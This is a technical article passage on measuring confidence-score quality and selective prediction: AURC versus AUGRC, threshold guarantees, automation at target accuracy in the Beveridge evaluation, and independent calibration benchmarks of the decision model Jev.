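An example with five cases, sorted from highest to lowest confidence, shows the difference between the two areas. In the first order, the decisions are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. In the second, the first error moves to the top, so the decisions are wrong, right, right, right, wrong. Each row of the table adds one accepted case.

| Accepted | First order | Selective risk | Generalized risk | Second order | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
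|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | wrong | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | right | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.33 | 0.20 | right | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | right | 0.25 | 0.20 | right | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Average** | | **0.197** | **0.16** | | **0.497** | **0.24** |

The average of each selective-risk column is its AURC, and the average of each generalized-risk column is its AUGRC. Moving one error from third place to first multiplies AURC by about 2.5 and AUGRC by 1.5. The gap widens with more cases. Among 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

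*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weights. If G is the share of all cases with lower confidence than a given case, an error on that case has weight −ln(1 − G) in AURC. This weight is 0.69 at median confidence and 4.6 at the edge of the most confident 1%, and it has no upper limit. In AUGRC, the weight is G.

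Because of these weights, AURC can rate the worse system higher. In a 20-case example from Traub and colleagues, one system has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than another but a better AURC, because the other makes one very confident error. They found the same fault on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first system took its confidence score from a network trained with an extra option to abstain, and the second from running a network many times with random parts switched off. The first was more accurate and ranked its errors better, yet the second had the better AURC because of a few confident errors among the first system's 446. The photographs behind both systems' most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. When AUGRC replaced AURC, the first system rose from eighth to third place among 13 methods, and the second fell from fifth to seventh.

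That example comes from a comparison of 13 methods of scoring confidence on six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), wildlife camera images (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON-17) and grouped photographs of objects and animals (BREEDS). Traub and colleagues averaged each method's rank over 500 random resamplings of each test set to allow for chance. The top three methods changed on five of the six datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC.

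However, the count depends on the procedure. In the appendix's ranks on the original test sets, the top three change on only three datasets (BREEDS, CIFAR-10 and SVHN), and all 13 methods keep their places on CAMELYON-17. The choice of area matters when methods score closely, but it seldom turns a poor method into a good one. No method came first in every experiment under either area, and none of the newer scores beat the ordinary highest class probability every time.

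### Estimating the areas from a sample

A tester sees only a sample of the population, so the share G is unknown and has to be estimated from each case's rank in the sample. Zhou and colleagues found that, as a result, the usual AURC calculation gives confident errors slightly too little weight on average and unconfident ones slightly too much. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, and the estimate approaches the true value at a rate of √(ln(n)/n) for n cases.

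The largest weights are also the least certain. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, in a sample of 1,000, an error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, which is typically off by 0.03. An error at the very top has a weight of about 7.5, which is typically off by 1.3. A small test set may contain only one or two errors near the top, so whether the sample happens to include them can decide the result.

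Zhou and colleagues also split large test sets of photographs and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared each batch's AURC with that of the full set. On the photographs, the average discrepancy fell steadily as the batches grew. SELE, a rival estimate, did not converge to the true AURC. Franc and colleagues had proposed it as an approximation that is easier to use in training, and had claimed that twice its value is never below the AURC. That claim is false when only the most confident of five predictions is wrong, because the AURC is then 0.457 and twice the SELE score is 0.40. SELE is a poor estimate of AURC because it is the same sum as AUGRC, which gave 0.16 and 0.24 in the table above.

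Software packages also compute the areas in different ways. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) draws straight lines between the points of the generalized-risk curve instead of averaging their heights. This lowers AUGRC by the error rate divided by 2n. In the five-case example, the error rate is 0.4, so the values fall from 0.16 and 0.24 to 0.12 and 0.20. When two systems differ in accuracy, the subtraction can change which one ranks first. Suppose that, out of ten cases, one system is wrong only on its most confident case and another is wrong on its sixth, eighth, ninth and tenth. Averaging gives 0.10 and 0.11, so the first system ranks higher. Straight lines give 0.095 and 0.090, so the second does.

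*Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns that parts of the risk-coverage curve may be missing as coverage approaches zero, because selective risk is undefined when the software accepts no cases. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) therefore starts its curve at one accepted case. The study tested its classifier on five separate portions of the data, rescaling the confidences in each with its own temperature. Pooling the five sets of decisions can give an AURC quite different from the average of the five separate values, because the confidences are on different scales. The study bases its conclusions on the separate values.

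Two systems that make identical decisions have the same accuracy, so comparing their accuracy requires no labels. They may still rank those decisions differently by confidence. Kuboyama gives the example of two images, the first with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and the second with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. A score equal to the highest probability ranks the first image higher, while a score equal to the gap between the top two probabilities ranks the second higher, by 0.32 to 0.21. Which score is better depends on which image the classifier got wrong, so comparing the scores requires labels.

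Kuboyama then measured how many labels a tester must read to be certain which confidence score has the lowest AUGRC on a fixed set of images, whatever the unread labels turn out to be. With three scores and 10,000 CIFAR images, the tester needed between 68% and 91% of the labels, depending on the network and dataset. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%. In 108 comparisons of simpler models on nine other datasets, the labels of the cases on which the models disagreed were always enough to determine which model was most accurate, but never enough to determine which had the lowest AUGRC. A tester who accepts a statistical estimate instead of certainty can read fewer labels. Still, the results show that a few hundred labels, enough to find a large difference in accuracy, may be too few to determine which of several similar confidence scores is best.

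### Averaging over coverages nobody would use

Both areas give some weight to every coverage from 0% to 100%. Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random, but companies don't choose coverage that way. Performance at 5% coverage is irrelevant to a support desk that needs to automate at least half of its tickets, as is performance at 90% to a hospital that will never automate more than a third of its scans.

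Systems A and B show the cost of ignoring this. With random selection among equal confidences, B has the better value on both areas:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| AURC | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| AUGRC | 0.060 | 0.058 |

A user with k = 4 who bought B on this evidence would earn 340 instead of 400. System A has the lower risk at every coverage from about 25% to 63%, but averaging over all coverages hides this. AUGRC is also a risky choice for users with very high cost ratios, who accept only the most confident decisions. It gives low coverages little weight because few accepted errors can occur there. AURC gives those coverages more weight, but then a handful of doubtful labels can decide the ranking.

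The usual response is to score only part of the curve. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverages or risks are irrelevant. If a company knows that it will automate between 30% and 60% of cases, it can average the generalized risk over that range alone. A then correctly scores better than B, with 0.023 against 0.040. The company has to state the range before it sees the test results, because choosing it afterwards makes a system look better than it is, just as choosing a threshold afterwards does.

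Some studies report both the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and the selective risk at a few fixed coverages. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on checking scientific claims, reports AURC and the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which it describes as the practically relevant points. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classifiers, reports AURC and the risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Readers can use these figures to see whether two curves cross, which they can't tell from the area alone. A plot of the whole curve over the stated range is better still, because two curves can also cross between the reported points.

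### Why neither area measures calibration

Rescaling the confidences without changing their order leaves both areas unchanged, and when two systems make the same decisions, comparing them by AUGRC is equivalent to comparing them by AUROC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas and correctly interprets them as measures of how well the system ranks its errors. *ShiftGuard* reports the ECE and Brier penalty separately, as evidence of whether the scores can be read as probabilities.

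An overconfident copy of System A might make the same 1,000 decisions but report 0.99 where A reports 0.96, and 0.90 where A reports 0.64. Its AURC would still be 0.089 and its AUGRC 0.060. A user who trusted its confidences and set the threshold from k would accept all 1,000 decisions at k = 2 and k = 4, and 500 at k = 30. At those three values of k, the copy would score 400, 0 and −120, while the original scores 440, 400 and 0.

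## Document decisions: how much can be automated at a target accuracy

A company that wants to automate decisions can set the accuracy it needs and measure what share of decisions the software can accept at that accuracy. This is more direct than measuring an area under a curve, from which the company can learn little. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, uses this measure to compare two new decision models with Jev and five general language models. At a target of 95%, the decision models automate most of the work and the language models automate none of it. Jothi credits calibration for the difference, but the measure cannot support that explanation.

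### The Beveridge evaluation

Jothi developed both new models. Beveridge-Large-C has 398 million parameters and runs on a laptop. It combines a text encoder with a rule engine that finds amounts and dates in a document and computes exact comparisons, sums and counts. Beveridge-Pro-C is an adapted version of Gemma 4 26B, an open language model from Google. It labels each option with a letter and reads each letter's probability from inside the network, without generating text.

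Every system answered the same 10,238 questions, which came from three tests:

- 5,700 questions from Beveridge-Bench, Jothi's own set of computer-generated invoices, security logs, service alerts and support tickets;
- 2,000 from a public test of typed decisions, which are questions with a fixed set of answers;
- 2,538 from Aegis 2.0, a public dataset for judging whether a request to an AI system is safe.

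Each language model received a document with all the questions about it and wrote out a probability for every option in JSON. Jothi switched off extended reasoning, or set it to low for gpt-oss 120B. A reply that was still unreadable after one retry counted as wrong.

To measure how much could be automated, Jothi sorted each system's answers by confidence and accepted them, starting with the most confident, as long as the accuracy of the accepted answers stayed at or above the target. Answers with the same confidence had to be accepted together, since no threshold can separate them.

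| System | Accuracy on all answers | Automated at 95% accuracy | Automated at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large-C | 87.0% | 76% | 93% |
| Beveridge-Pro-C | 86.0% | 69% | 90% |
| Jev | 81.1% | 59% | 77% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 81.4% | 0% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 0% | 71% |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 71.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 68.7% | 0% | 0% |

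A model's overall accuracy limits the share of answers it can automate. At a 95% target, even a perfect ranking would let Jev automate only 0.811/0.95, or 85%, of its answers, and Beveridge-Large-C 92%. These limits differ by 6 points, but the models' actual results differ by 17, which suggests that Large-C also ranks its answers better.

Differences in accuracy cannot explain the cases where a model automates no decisions. Jev and gpt-oss 120B are almost equally accurate and automate similar shares of decisions at a target accuracy of 90%, but at 95% Jev automates 59% and gpt-oss 120B automates none.

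Taken literally, Jothi's rule is also sensitive to early mistakes. At a 95% target, one error among the first 19 answers would bring accuracy below the target and stop the count. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) uses a safer definition, the lowest threshold that meets the target even if some higher thresholds miss it.

### Ties at maximal confidence

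The zeros come from tied confidence scores. Each of the five language models gave its highest confidence to between 23% and 67% of its answers, and for every model, fewer than 95% of those answers were right.

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 1.00 to 600 of its 1,000 answers, and 564 of those 600 (94%) are right. Any threshold that accepts one of these answers accepts all 600, so the software can't automate any answers at a 95% target. At a 90% target, it can accept all 600, plus another 120 if the next answers are right 70% of the time, which brings coverage to 72%. Lowering the target by five points therefore raises automation from 0% to 72%, much like the jumps for gpt-oss and Gemma. If six more of the 600 answers had been correct, automation at the 95% target would have been 60%.

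Accepting a random half of the block doesn't help, because that half would also be about 94% right. The model needs confidences that separate the answers more likely to be right from the rest. Suppose it gave the same 600 answers with slightly different confidences, and the 300 with the highest confidence were 98% right while the other 300 were 90% right. The software could then accept the first 300 and about 180 of the others at 95% accuracy, for a coverage of 48%.

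Other studies have found the same weakness in language models' confidence. Shen asked eleven small models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Every model's median confidence was between 80 and 100 on both sets. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but the AUROC of its confidence was 0.509, barely better than chance. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Think had nearly uniform confidence, and selecting their most confident answers barely improved accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 answered 85.3% of all questions correctly, but only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. Not every general language model has this weakness, however. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% on the 30% it was most confident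 about.

The way Jothi obtained the confidences may also have contributed to the gap. Beveridge-Pro-C's confidences come from the network's internal scores, which can take almost any value, while the general models wrote theirs as text, where round numbers are common. Taking Gemma 4 31B's confidences from its internal scores for the option letters would show how much of the gap comes from this difference. Jothi tested each language model with only one prompt format and through one hosting provider, and acknowledges that their results may change with the prompt.

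### Does calibration produce the automation?

This measure doesn't test Jothi's claim that "calibration is what turns accuracy into automation," because it sets each system's cut-off using the test's correct answers and so doesn't depend on the confidences being calibrated. If Beveridge-Large-C reported the square of every confidence, its calibration would be worse, but it would still automate 76% of decisions at a 95% target because its answers would stay in the same order.

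Better calibration would not help the language models automate more decisions either. In the invented example, recalibration could correct the tied block's confidence from 1.00 to 0.94. The block would then be perfectly calibrated, but the model would still automate nothing at a 95% accuracy target. Some forms of recalibration also create ties. Isotonic regression replaces the original confidences with a rising series of steps fitted to labelled answers. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from about 20 to about 5, and in the worst cases to one.

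The results for the two Beveridge models also count against the claim. On the three tests in the pool, Beveridge-Large-C has ECEs of 0.029, 0.170 and 0.034, and Beveridge-Pro-C has ECEs of 0.032, 0.040 and 0.024. Weighted by the number of questions, the averages are 0.058 and 0.032. Beveridge-Pro-C, the larger model, is therefore better calibrated within the tests, and the two are about equally accurate, but Beveridge-Large-C automates 76%, compared with 69% for Beveridge-Pro-C.

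A direct experiment would be to switch off the models' calibration step and measure again how much can be automated. Jothi lists a run without calibration as unfinished at the time of writing.

### One threshold for several tasks

Calibration can still raise the score in one way, because the measure pools three tests and applies a single threshold to all of them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about invoices, where it is overconfident, and 1,000 about tickets, where it is underconfident:

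| Answers | Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 about invoices | 0.99 | 92% |
| 500 about invoices | 0.90 | 60% |
| 500 about tickets | 0.80 | 99% |
| 500 about tickets | 0.50 | 75% |

The model ranks its answers correctly within each task. When the tasks are pooled, however, the group with 0.99 confidence ranks first but is only 92% right, and accuracy is also below 95% at every lower threshold, so no answers can be automated at a 95% target. If each group's confidence matched its accuracy, the better ticket answers would rank first at 0.99 and the better invoice answers second at 0.92. Together those 1,000 answers are 95.5% right, so automation would rise from 0% to 50%.

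The gain comes from putting both tasks on a common scale, and the confidences on that scale need not match actual accuracy. Squaring all the corrected confidences, for example, would leave the 50% unchanged. A company with labels for both tasks could get the same result from the original confidences by setting thresholds of 0.99 for invoices and 0.80 for tickets.

Jothi's calibration step can have this effect because it fits a separate temperature for each type of question. For Beveridge-Large-C, the temperatures are 1.5 for yes/no questions, 1.2 for choices and 1.0 for ratings on a scale. The best temperature can vary much more between tasks. In Shen's study, it was 0.97 for the model Qwen2.5-7B on science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. A temperature fitted to one of these tasks would badly distort confidence on the other.

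A shared threshold can also accept far more requests on some tasks than on others, even when calibration looks equally good on all of them. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three decision models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. With a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna accepted 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The ECE in each language was within 1.8 percentage points of the English figure. Part of the gap is justified, because the model is less accurate in some languages. But among requests it answered correctly in both English and another language, it still accepted the English version more often, by 11 percentage points on average. Speakers of other languages therefore wait for a person more often, even when the model has the right answer.

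Pooling different kinds of question also hides errors. Beveridge-Large-C got all 3,600 answers right across 12 of the 19 kinds of question in Beveridge-Bench. If the software accepts all of these, it can add 1,800 answers that are only 85% right and still report 95% accuracy overall. A customer who needs only the harder decisions would see an error rate of 15%.

The choice of tests matters all the more because Jothi ran the comparison, built some of the models in it, and generated more than half of the data in the pool. The test documents use templates and formats that never appear in training, but similar generators produced part of the training data. The rule engine also suits these documents unusually well. Without the facts it supplies, accuracy falls from 93.0% to 75.6% on Beveridge-Bench but only by 0.2 points on the public typed decisions. On Banking77, a public set of banking messages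 with 77 possible intents, Jev is right 79.2% of the time and Beveridge-Large-C 63.6%. A pool with more questions of that kind could put Jev ahead.

### A fixed threshold of 0.8

Jothi also reports what happens when both models use a threshold of 0.8 on every test. This is closer to a test of calibration, because nobody adjusts the threshold to the answers. A threshold of 0.8 is right for a cost ratio of 4, so the reported figures also give a gain for each model:

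| Test | Model | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Gain per 100 cases at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Bench | Large-C | 86.9% | 98.9% | 82 |
| | Pro-C | 89.7% | 95.0% | 67 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Large-C | 57.0% | 94.2% | 40 |
| | Pro-C | 51.1% | 92.6% | 32 |
| Typed decisions | Large-C | 14.0% | 97.1% | 12 |
| | Pro-C | 61.7% | 91.5% | 35 |
| Support intents | Large-C | 72.6% | 95.0% | 54 |
| | Pro-C | 98.8% | 88.3% | 41 |

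Beveridge-Large-C is underconfident on typed decisions. Its accepted answers are almost all correct, but it accepts only 14% of cases. It earns about a third as much as Beveridge-Pro-C, although its overall accuracy is only 3.4 points lower.

The opposite fault appears on support intents, a set of customer requests outside the training data. Beveridge-Pro-C is more accurate than the smaller model there, at 88.0% against 85.6%, but it is so overconfident that it accepts nearly everything. The cost of its errors leaves it 13 points behind the smaller model, so a user without labels would lose money by choosing the more accurate model.

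Even these gains reflect both calibration and ranking. Separating the two would require each model's best gain at k = 4, using a threshold fitted on labels. Subtracting the gain at 0.8 from that best gain would give the gain lost to miscalibration.

Across the three pooled tests, the fixed threshold gives Beveridge-Large-C 65% coverage at 97.8% accuracy and Beveridge-Pro-C 75% coverage at 94.0%. Beveridge-Large-C, the smaller model, could have accepted more documents and still met a 95% accuracy target, while Beveridge-Pro-C misses it. Only someone with the correct answers could have known how far to move each model's threshold.

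### Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A company can use a labelled sample of its own to learn how far to move the threshold, but a threshold that only just meets the target on that sample is about as likely to miss it as to meet it on the next. Yao and colleagues fitted a threshold for each language on half of their requests, aiming for a selective risk of 5%, and applied it to the other half. Over 200 random splits, the risk on the second half exceeded 5% about half the time.

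The stricter procedure leaves a margin for chance:

1. The company states the highest selective risk it will tolerate and how often it will tolerate a wrong guarantee, usually 5% of the time.
2. For each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted decisions and the errors among them in a labelled sample.
3. From these two counts it computes an upper bound on the true risk. The Clopper-Pearson bound, the usual choice, is the highest risk at which so few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time.
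4. It takes the lowest threshold whose bound is within the tolerated risk. If there is none, it refers every case.
5. It checks the chosen threshold on labels that played no part in the choice.

The simplest case is a sample without errors. Suppose the company wants to claim that at least 95% of accepted decisions are right. If the true accuracy were exactly 95%, the chance that n independent decisions are all right would be 0.95ⁿ, and at any lower accuracy it would be smaller still. The claim has 95% confidence when this chance is no more than 5%:

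0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The company therefore needs 59 accepted decisions in a row without an error. With 58, a system that is only 95% accurate would still have a 5.1% chance of making no errors. If the sample contains one error, the company needs 93 decisions, and with two errors it needs 124. To claim 99% accuracy, it needs 299 decisions without an error.

These are counts of accepted decisions, so at 50% coverage the company must label about 118 cases to get 59. Many good classifiers would also fail a test this small. A classifier with a true accuracy of 98% has only a 30% chance of getting all 59 decisions right.

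The calculation assumes that the company fixed the threshold in advance. If it tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best one that passes, it has 20 chances to pass by luck. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% risk of a false pass by 20, which raises the number of error-free decisions required from 59 to 117.

*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) applies the procedure to software that operates a computer. A model takes a screenshot and an instruction and outputs a location to click. Wang and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty by sampling ten clicks and computing how widely they are spread. This score isn't a probability of being right, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense, but the bound works with any score that ranks the clicks.

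The risk targets a model can meet depend on how well its uncertainty separates right from wrong clicks. GTA1-7B clicked the right place 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.6% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but its uncertainty had a lower AUROC (0.63 against 0.80). As a result, UI-TARS met a target risk of 34%, while GTA1 had no valid threshold for targets below 46%. When the software referred uncertain clicks to the stronger Gemini 3 Pro, the best combination was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini alone.

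Wang and colleagues repeated the split into labelled sample and test set 100 times, and the average risk on the test sets stayed below every target. However, their algorithm tries every uncertainty value in the sample as a threshold without correcting for the number of thresholds tried, so the chance that the guarantee fails may be above the stated 5%. The average doesn't rule this out, because the guarantee is about how often the risk exceeds the target on individual splits.

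The mass-spectrometry study *When should we trust the annotation?* corrects for trying several thresholds. It splits its test set of 17,556 spectra in half, searches for a threshold on one half in at most 14 steps, and divides its permitted failure rate of 0.1% by the number of steps. With its stronger model, no threshold could guarantee a risk of at most 10% when the first-ranked molecule had to be correct. When the correct molecule only had to be among the first 20, the software could accept 15.5% of the spectra, and the risk on the other half was 6.7%. The measured risk was below the target wherever the search found a threshold.

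Risk guarantees are hardest to obtain when labels are few. With 200 labelled questions per task, Shen could guarantee a risk of at most 20% for only three of 22 combinations of model and task, and a risk of at most 10% for none. One of the three, Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, had a risk of 8.1% on the test set, but 200 labels were too few to prove that it was below 10%.

For Jothi's pool of 10,238 answers, the margin would be small. If half of the answers were used to choose the threshold and the software accepted 76% of that half, an error rate of about 4.4% among the accepted answers would be enough to guarantee a rate of at most 5% at a threshold fixed in advance. The automated shares in the comparison would probably fall only slightly. But the guarantee would cover only new questions drawn from the same mixture of generated documents, typed decisions and safety judgements. A company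 with a different mixture would have to choose its threshold again using its own labels.

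## Independent benchmarks of the decision model Jev

Jothi's comparison included Jev but was not independent. In autumn 2026, researchers outside TypeSafe published four tests that examine Jev's probabilities more closely. The tests differ mainly in where the correct answers come from. Deußer and colleagues' *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* uses the labels of public datasets. Sharma and colleagues' *TypedBench* generates questions and computes the answers from rules stated in each question. Porcedda's *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) uses problems whose correct answer is itself a probability. Li, He and Li's *Beyond Calibration* (2026) needs no correct answers because it checks whether Jev's probabilities for related questions contradict each other.

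| Test | Source of the correct answer | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deußer and colleagues | Labels in 37 public datasets | Average calibration and ranking on many tasks | Whether Jev saw the questions in training |
| *TypedBench* | Rules stated in the question | What acting on the probabilities costs | Performance on text written by real customers |
| Porcedda | Arithmetic on numbers in the input | The error in each single probability | Calibration when the evidence is ordinary text |
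| Li and colleagues | None | Contradictions between probabilities | Whether consistent probabilities are right |

### The same requests for Jev and two open models

Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests for tasks such as routing messages, judging sentiment, answering exam questions and spotting unfair contract terms. They wrote one template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from the training or validation data, and froze it before the real run. They then gave the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B.

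Deußer and colleagues read the open models' confidences from inside the network, as Jothi did with Beveridge-Pro-C. They took the exact probability of each option's code, such as A or B, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling changed little because valid codes typically accounted for 99.7% of Qwen's probability.

Exact option probabilities make a fairer comparison with Jev than written confidences, which often tie and lose much of the information in the network. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to write its probabilities in JSON, its 960 answers contained only eight distinct values, and 70% were either 0.05 or 0.95.

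Exact probabilities have weaknesses too. The templates were written for Jev, the open models had to answer without reasoning first, and the most likely first token may not match the answer a model would write in full. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen's exact probabilities were less consistent with each other than the probabilities it wrote out.

On each dataset's main measure, Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets and lower on nine, with one tie. It beat Gemma on all 37. Its accuracy ranged from 99.6% at identifying languages to 57.9% at rating sentiment on a five-point scale.

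Jev had no such lead in calibration. Over the 33 datasets with a suitable question, the average ECE was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. On average, Qwen, a general open model, was as well calibrated as Jev, which TypeSafe markets for its calibrated probabilities.

### Calibration by type of question

The averages hide large differences between Jev's types of question. The table pools the answers within each type.

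| Type of question | Jev's error | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One yes/no question | Average probability of yes 0.465, actual share 0.518 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| One yes/no question per label | Average probability of yes 0.209, actual share 0.041 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Most users should expect a higher calibration error than the Choice figure, because three large datasets supply 63% of the answers. When every dataset counts equally, Jev's average ECE rises to 0.061. Calibration error is largest where accuracy is low. On Emotion, a set of short messages with noisy labels, Jev was right 58.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.279.

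In the last row, a single request might contain 28 questions about which emotions a comment expresses. Jev answers each one in isolation, so it cannot take into account that only one or two emotions usually apply, and it answers yes too often.

Jev often ranked cases well even where its probabilities were poor. On a set of 116 messages, some of which tried to hijack an AI system with hidden instructions, its AUROC was 0.982. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised no false alarms but missed half of the attacks.

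Deußer and colleagues also used 1,000 labelled examples per dataset to fit the thresholds that maximised F1, which is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of flagged cases and the number that should be flagged. On a set of online contracts with eight kinds of unfair clause, replacing the fixed threshold with fitted ones raised Jev's F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 and Qwen's from 0.58 to 0.76, nearly closing the gap between them.

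The fitted thresholds are evidence of miscalibration. Flagging one more case with probability p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is above half the current F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold that maximizes F1 for calibrated probabilities is never above 0.5. The median fitted threshold for Jev's 28 emotion questions was 0.86.

Labels did not help on every task. When Jev decided whether clauses in German consumer contracts were void, F1 stayed at 0.20 because the AUROC was only 0.784 and no threshold could separate void clauses from valid ones.

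### Selective prediction and Jev's confidence value

To test selective prediction, Deußer and colleagues ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured accuracy on the top half:

| Dataset | Jev, all answers | Jev, top half | Qwen, all answers | Qwen, top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (banking messages) | 79.7% | 96.3% | 77.4% | 94.5% |
| ANLI (logical inference) | 73.9% | 86.9% | 74.0% | 88.0% |
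| MMLU (exam questions) | 91.8% | 98.1% | 81.7% | 97.6% |
| Belebele (reading, 122 languages) | 86.7% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 97.7% |

On MMLU, Jev's ten-point lead in accuracy shrinks to half a point when both models may refer half of the questions instead of answering them. A company that plans to automate only its easiest cases would gain little from Jev's higher overall accuracy on this benchmark. These results depend only on how each model ranks the questions by confidence, not on the numerical confidence values.

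Those values need care, because the "confidence" that Jev returns with a Choice is not the probability of the chosen option. For K options and a top probability p, the documented formula is

confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

Jev's confidence value is 0 for a pure guess and 1 for certainty. A confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 with two options, 0.925 with four, and about 0.901 with 77. If a company with a cost ratio of 9 applies its threshold of 0.90 to the confidence value of a two-option question, it will refer every case with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, as if its cost ratio were 19. The cost rule applies to the option's probability, which Jev also returns.

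### Results that may not carry over to new tasks

Jev may have seen some of the public questions in training. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet Jev was right on 94.3% of MMLU's calculation-heavy questions and 91.3% of the others. Both open models scored lower on the calculation-heavy questions, and so did Jev on C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to the MMLU questions the most plausible explanation, although they could not confirm it. If they are right, good calibration on MMLU is weak evidence that Jev will be well calibrated on new questions.

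Jev's calibration also failed to carry over to several tasks that required a sequence of actions, though its probabilities were useful in blackjack. There, decisions with a probability of at least 0.90 matched the best play 99.9% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those below 0.60. But in FrozenLake, where a player crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, only 30% of Jev's moves were optimal. Its average top probabilities for right and wrong moves were within 0.01 of each other, at about 0.70, so no threshold could have picked out the good moves.

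### Generated questions and changes of wording

*TypedBench* generates new questions so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. One task is to give a support ticket a priority from 0 to 4. The rule gives 0, 1 or 2 points for urgency, one more if the customer is angry, and another if the customer has a gold or enterprise account. For example, an angry enterprise customer who can still log in but wants to change the account's email address gets a 3, with one point each for urgency, anger and account type. Sharma and colleagues tested Jev and five versions of two open decision models, Kev and Laya, on 500 tickets.

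Each question had several friendly wordings, which stated the same rule in different words, and adversarial wordings meant to mislead. One adversarial wording included a hint that 1 is the typical priority. Jev's accuracy on priority ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% across the friendly wordings alone, with a median of 87.4%, and the adversarial wordings lowered it further. On phishing emails, accuracy fell from 99% to 76% when the question changed from whether the message was an attack to whether it was safe to treat as genuine.

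The 37-dataset evaluation used a single template per dataset, which stops testers from picking the most flattering wording but cannot reveal swings of this size. These swings also matter for thresholds, because calibration measured with one wording may not hold for another.

Precise wording can also help. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, the study of police crash reports, Rafe and Das found that a question about aggressive driving also picked up police pursuits. When they reworded the question to exclude them and ran it again, the average probability of aggression fell from 0.40 to 0.16 among 13 reports that mentioned a pursuit, while answers to the other yes/no questions hardly changed.

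On ticket priority, Jev's calibration error was 2.2 times what sampling noise alone would produce, and its probabilities were too low for how often it was right. It was the best of the six models at ranking its answers by confidence. It could have accepted 80% of tickets with at most 5% errors, compared with 20% for the next-best model. On four series of increasingly serious complaints, Jev's average severity rating never fell from one complaint to the next.

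Jev was underconfident on the generated questions, but its Choice answers on the public datasets were mostly overconfident. Both studies used version 1.13.0, and the difference probably comes from the tasks. Jev answers many of the generated questions almost perfectly, which leaves little room for its confidence to be too high, while noisy labels in the public datasets lower its measured accuracy. Whatever the cause, a single correction for the whole model would make calibration worse on some tasks.

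Jev was underconfident on average, but it still made confident mistakes. Sharma and colleagues removed the account type from the tickets, so that two priority levels fitted equally well and neither deserved a probability above about 0.50. Jev gave its top level an average of 0.89. When they removed the correct queue from the options, Jev's average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.89. Many of these unanswerable cases would clear a confidence threshold of 0.80.

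### What acting on the probabilities costs

*TypedBench* also puts a price on errors. On ticket priority, each level too low costs 2 and each level too high costs 1:

| True priority | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
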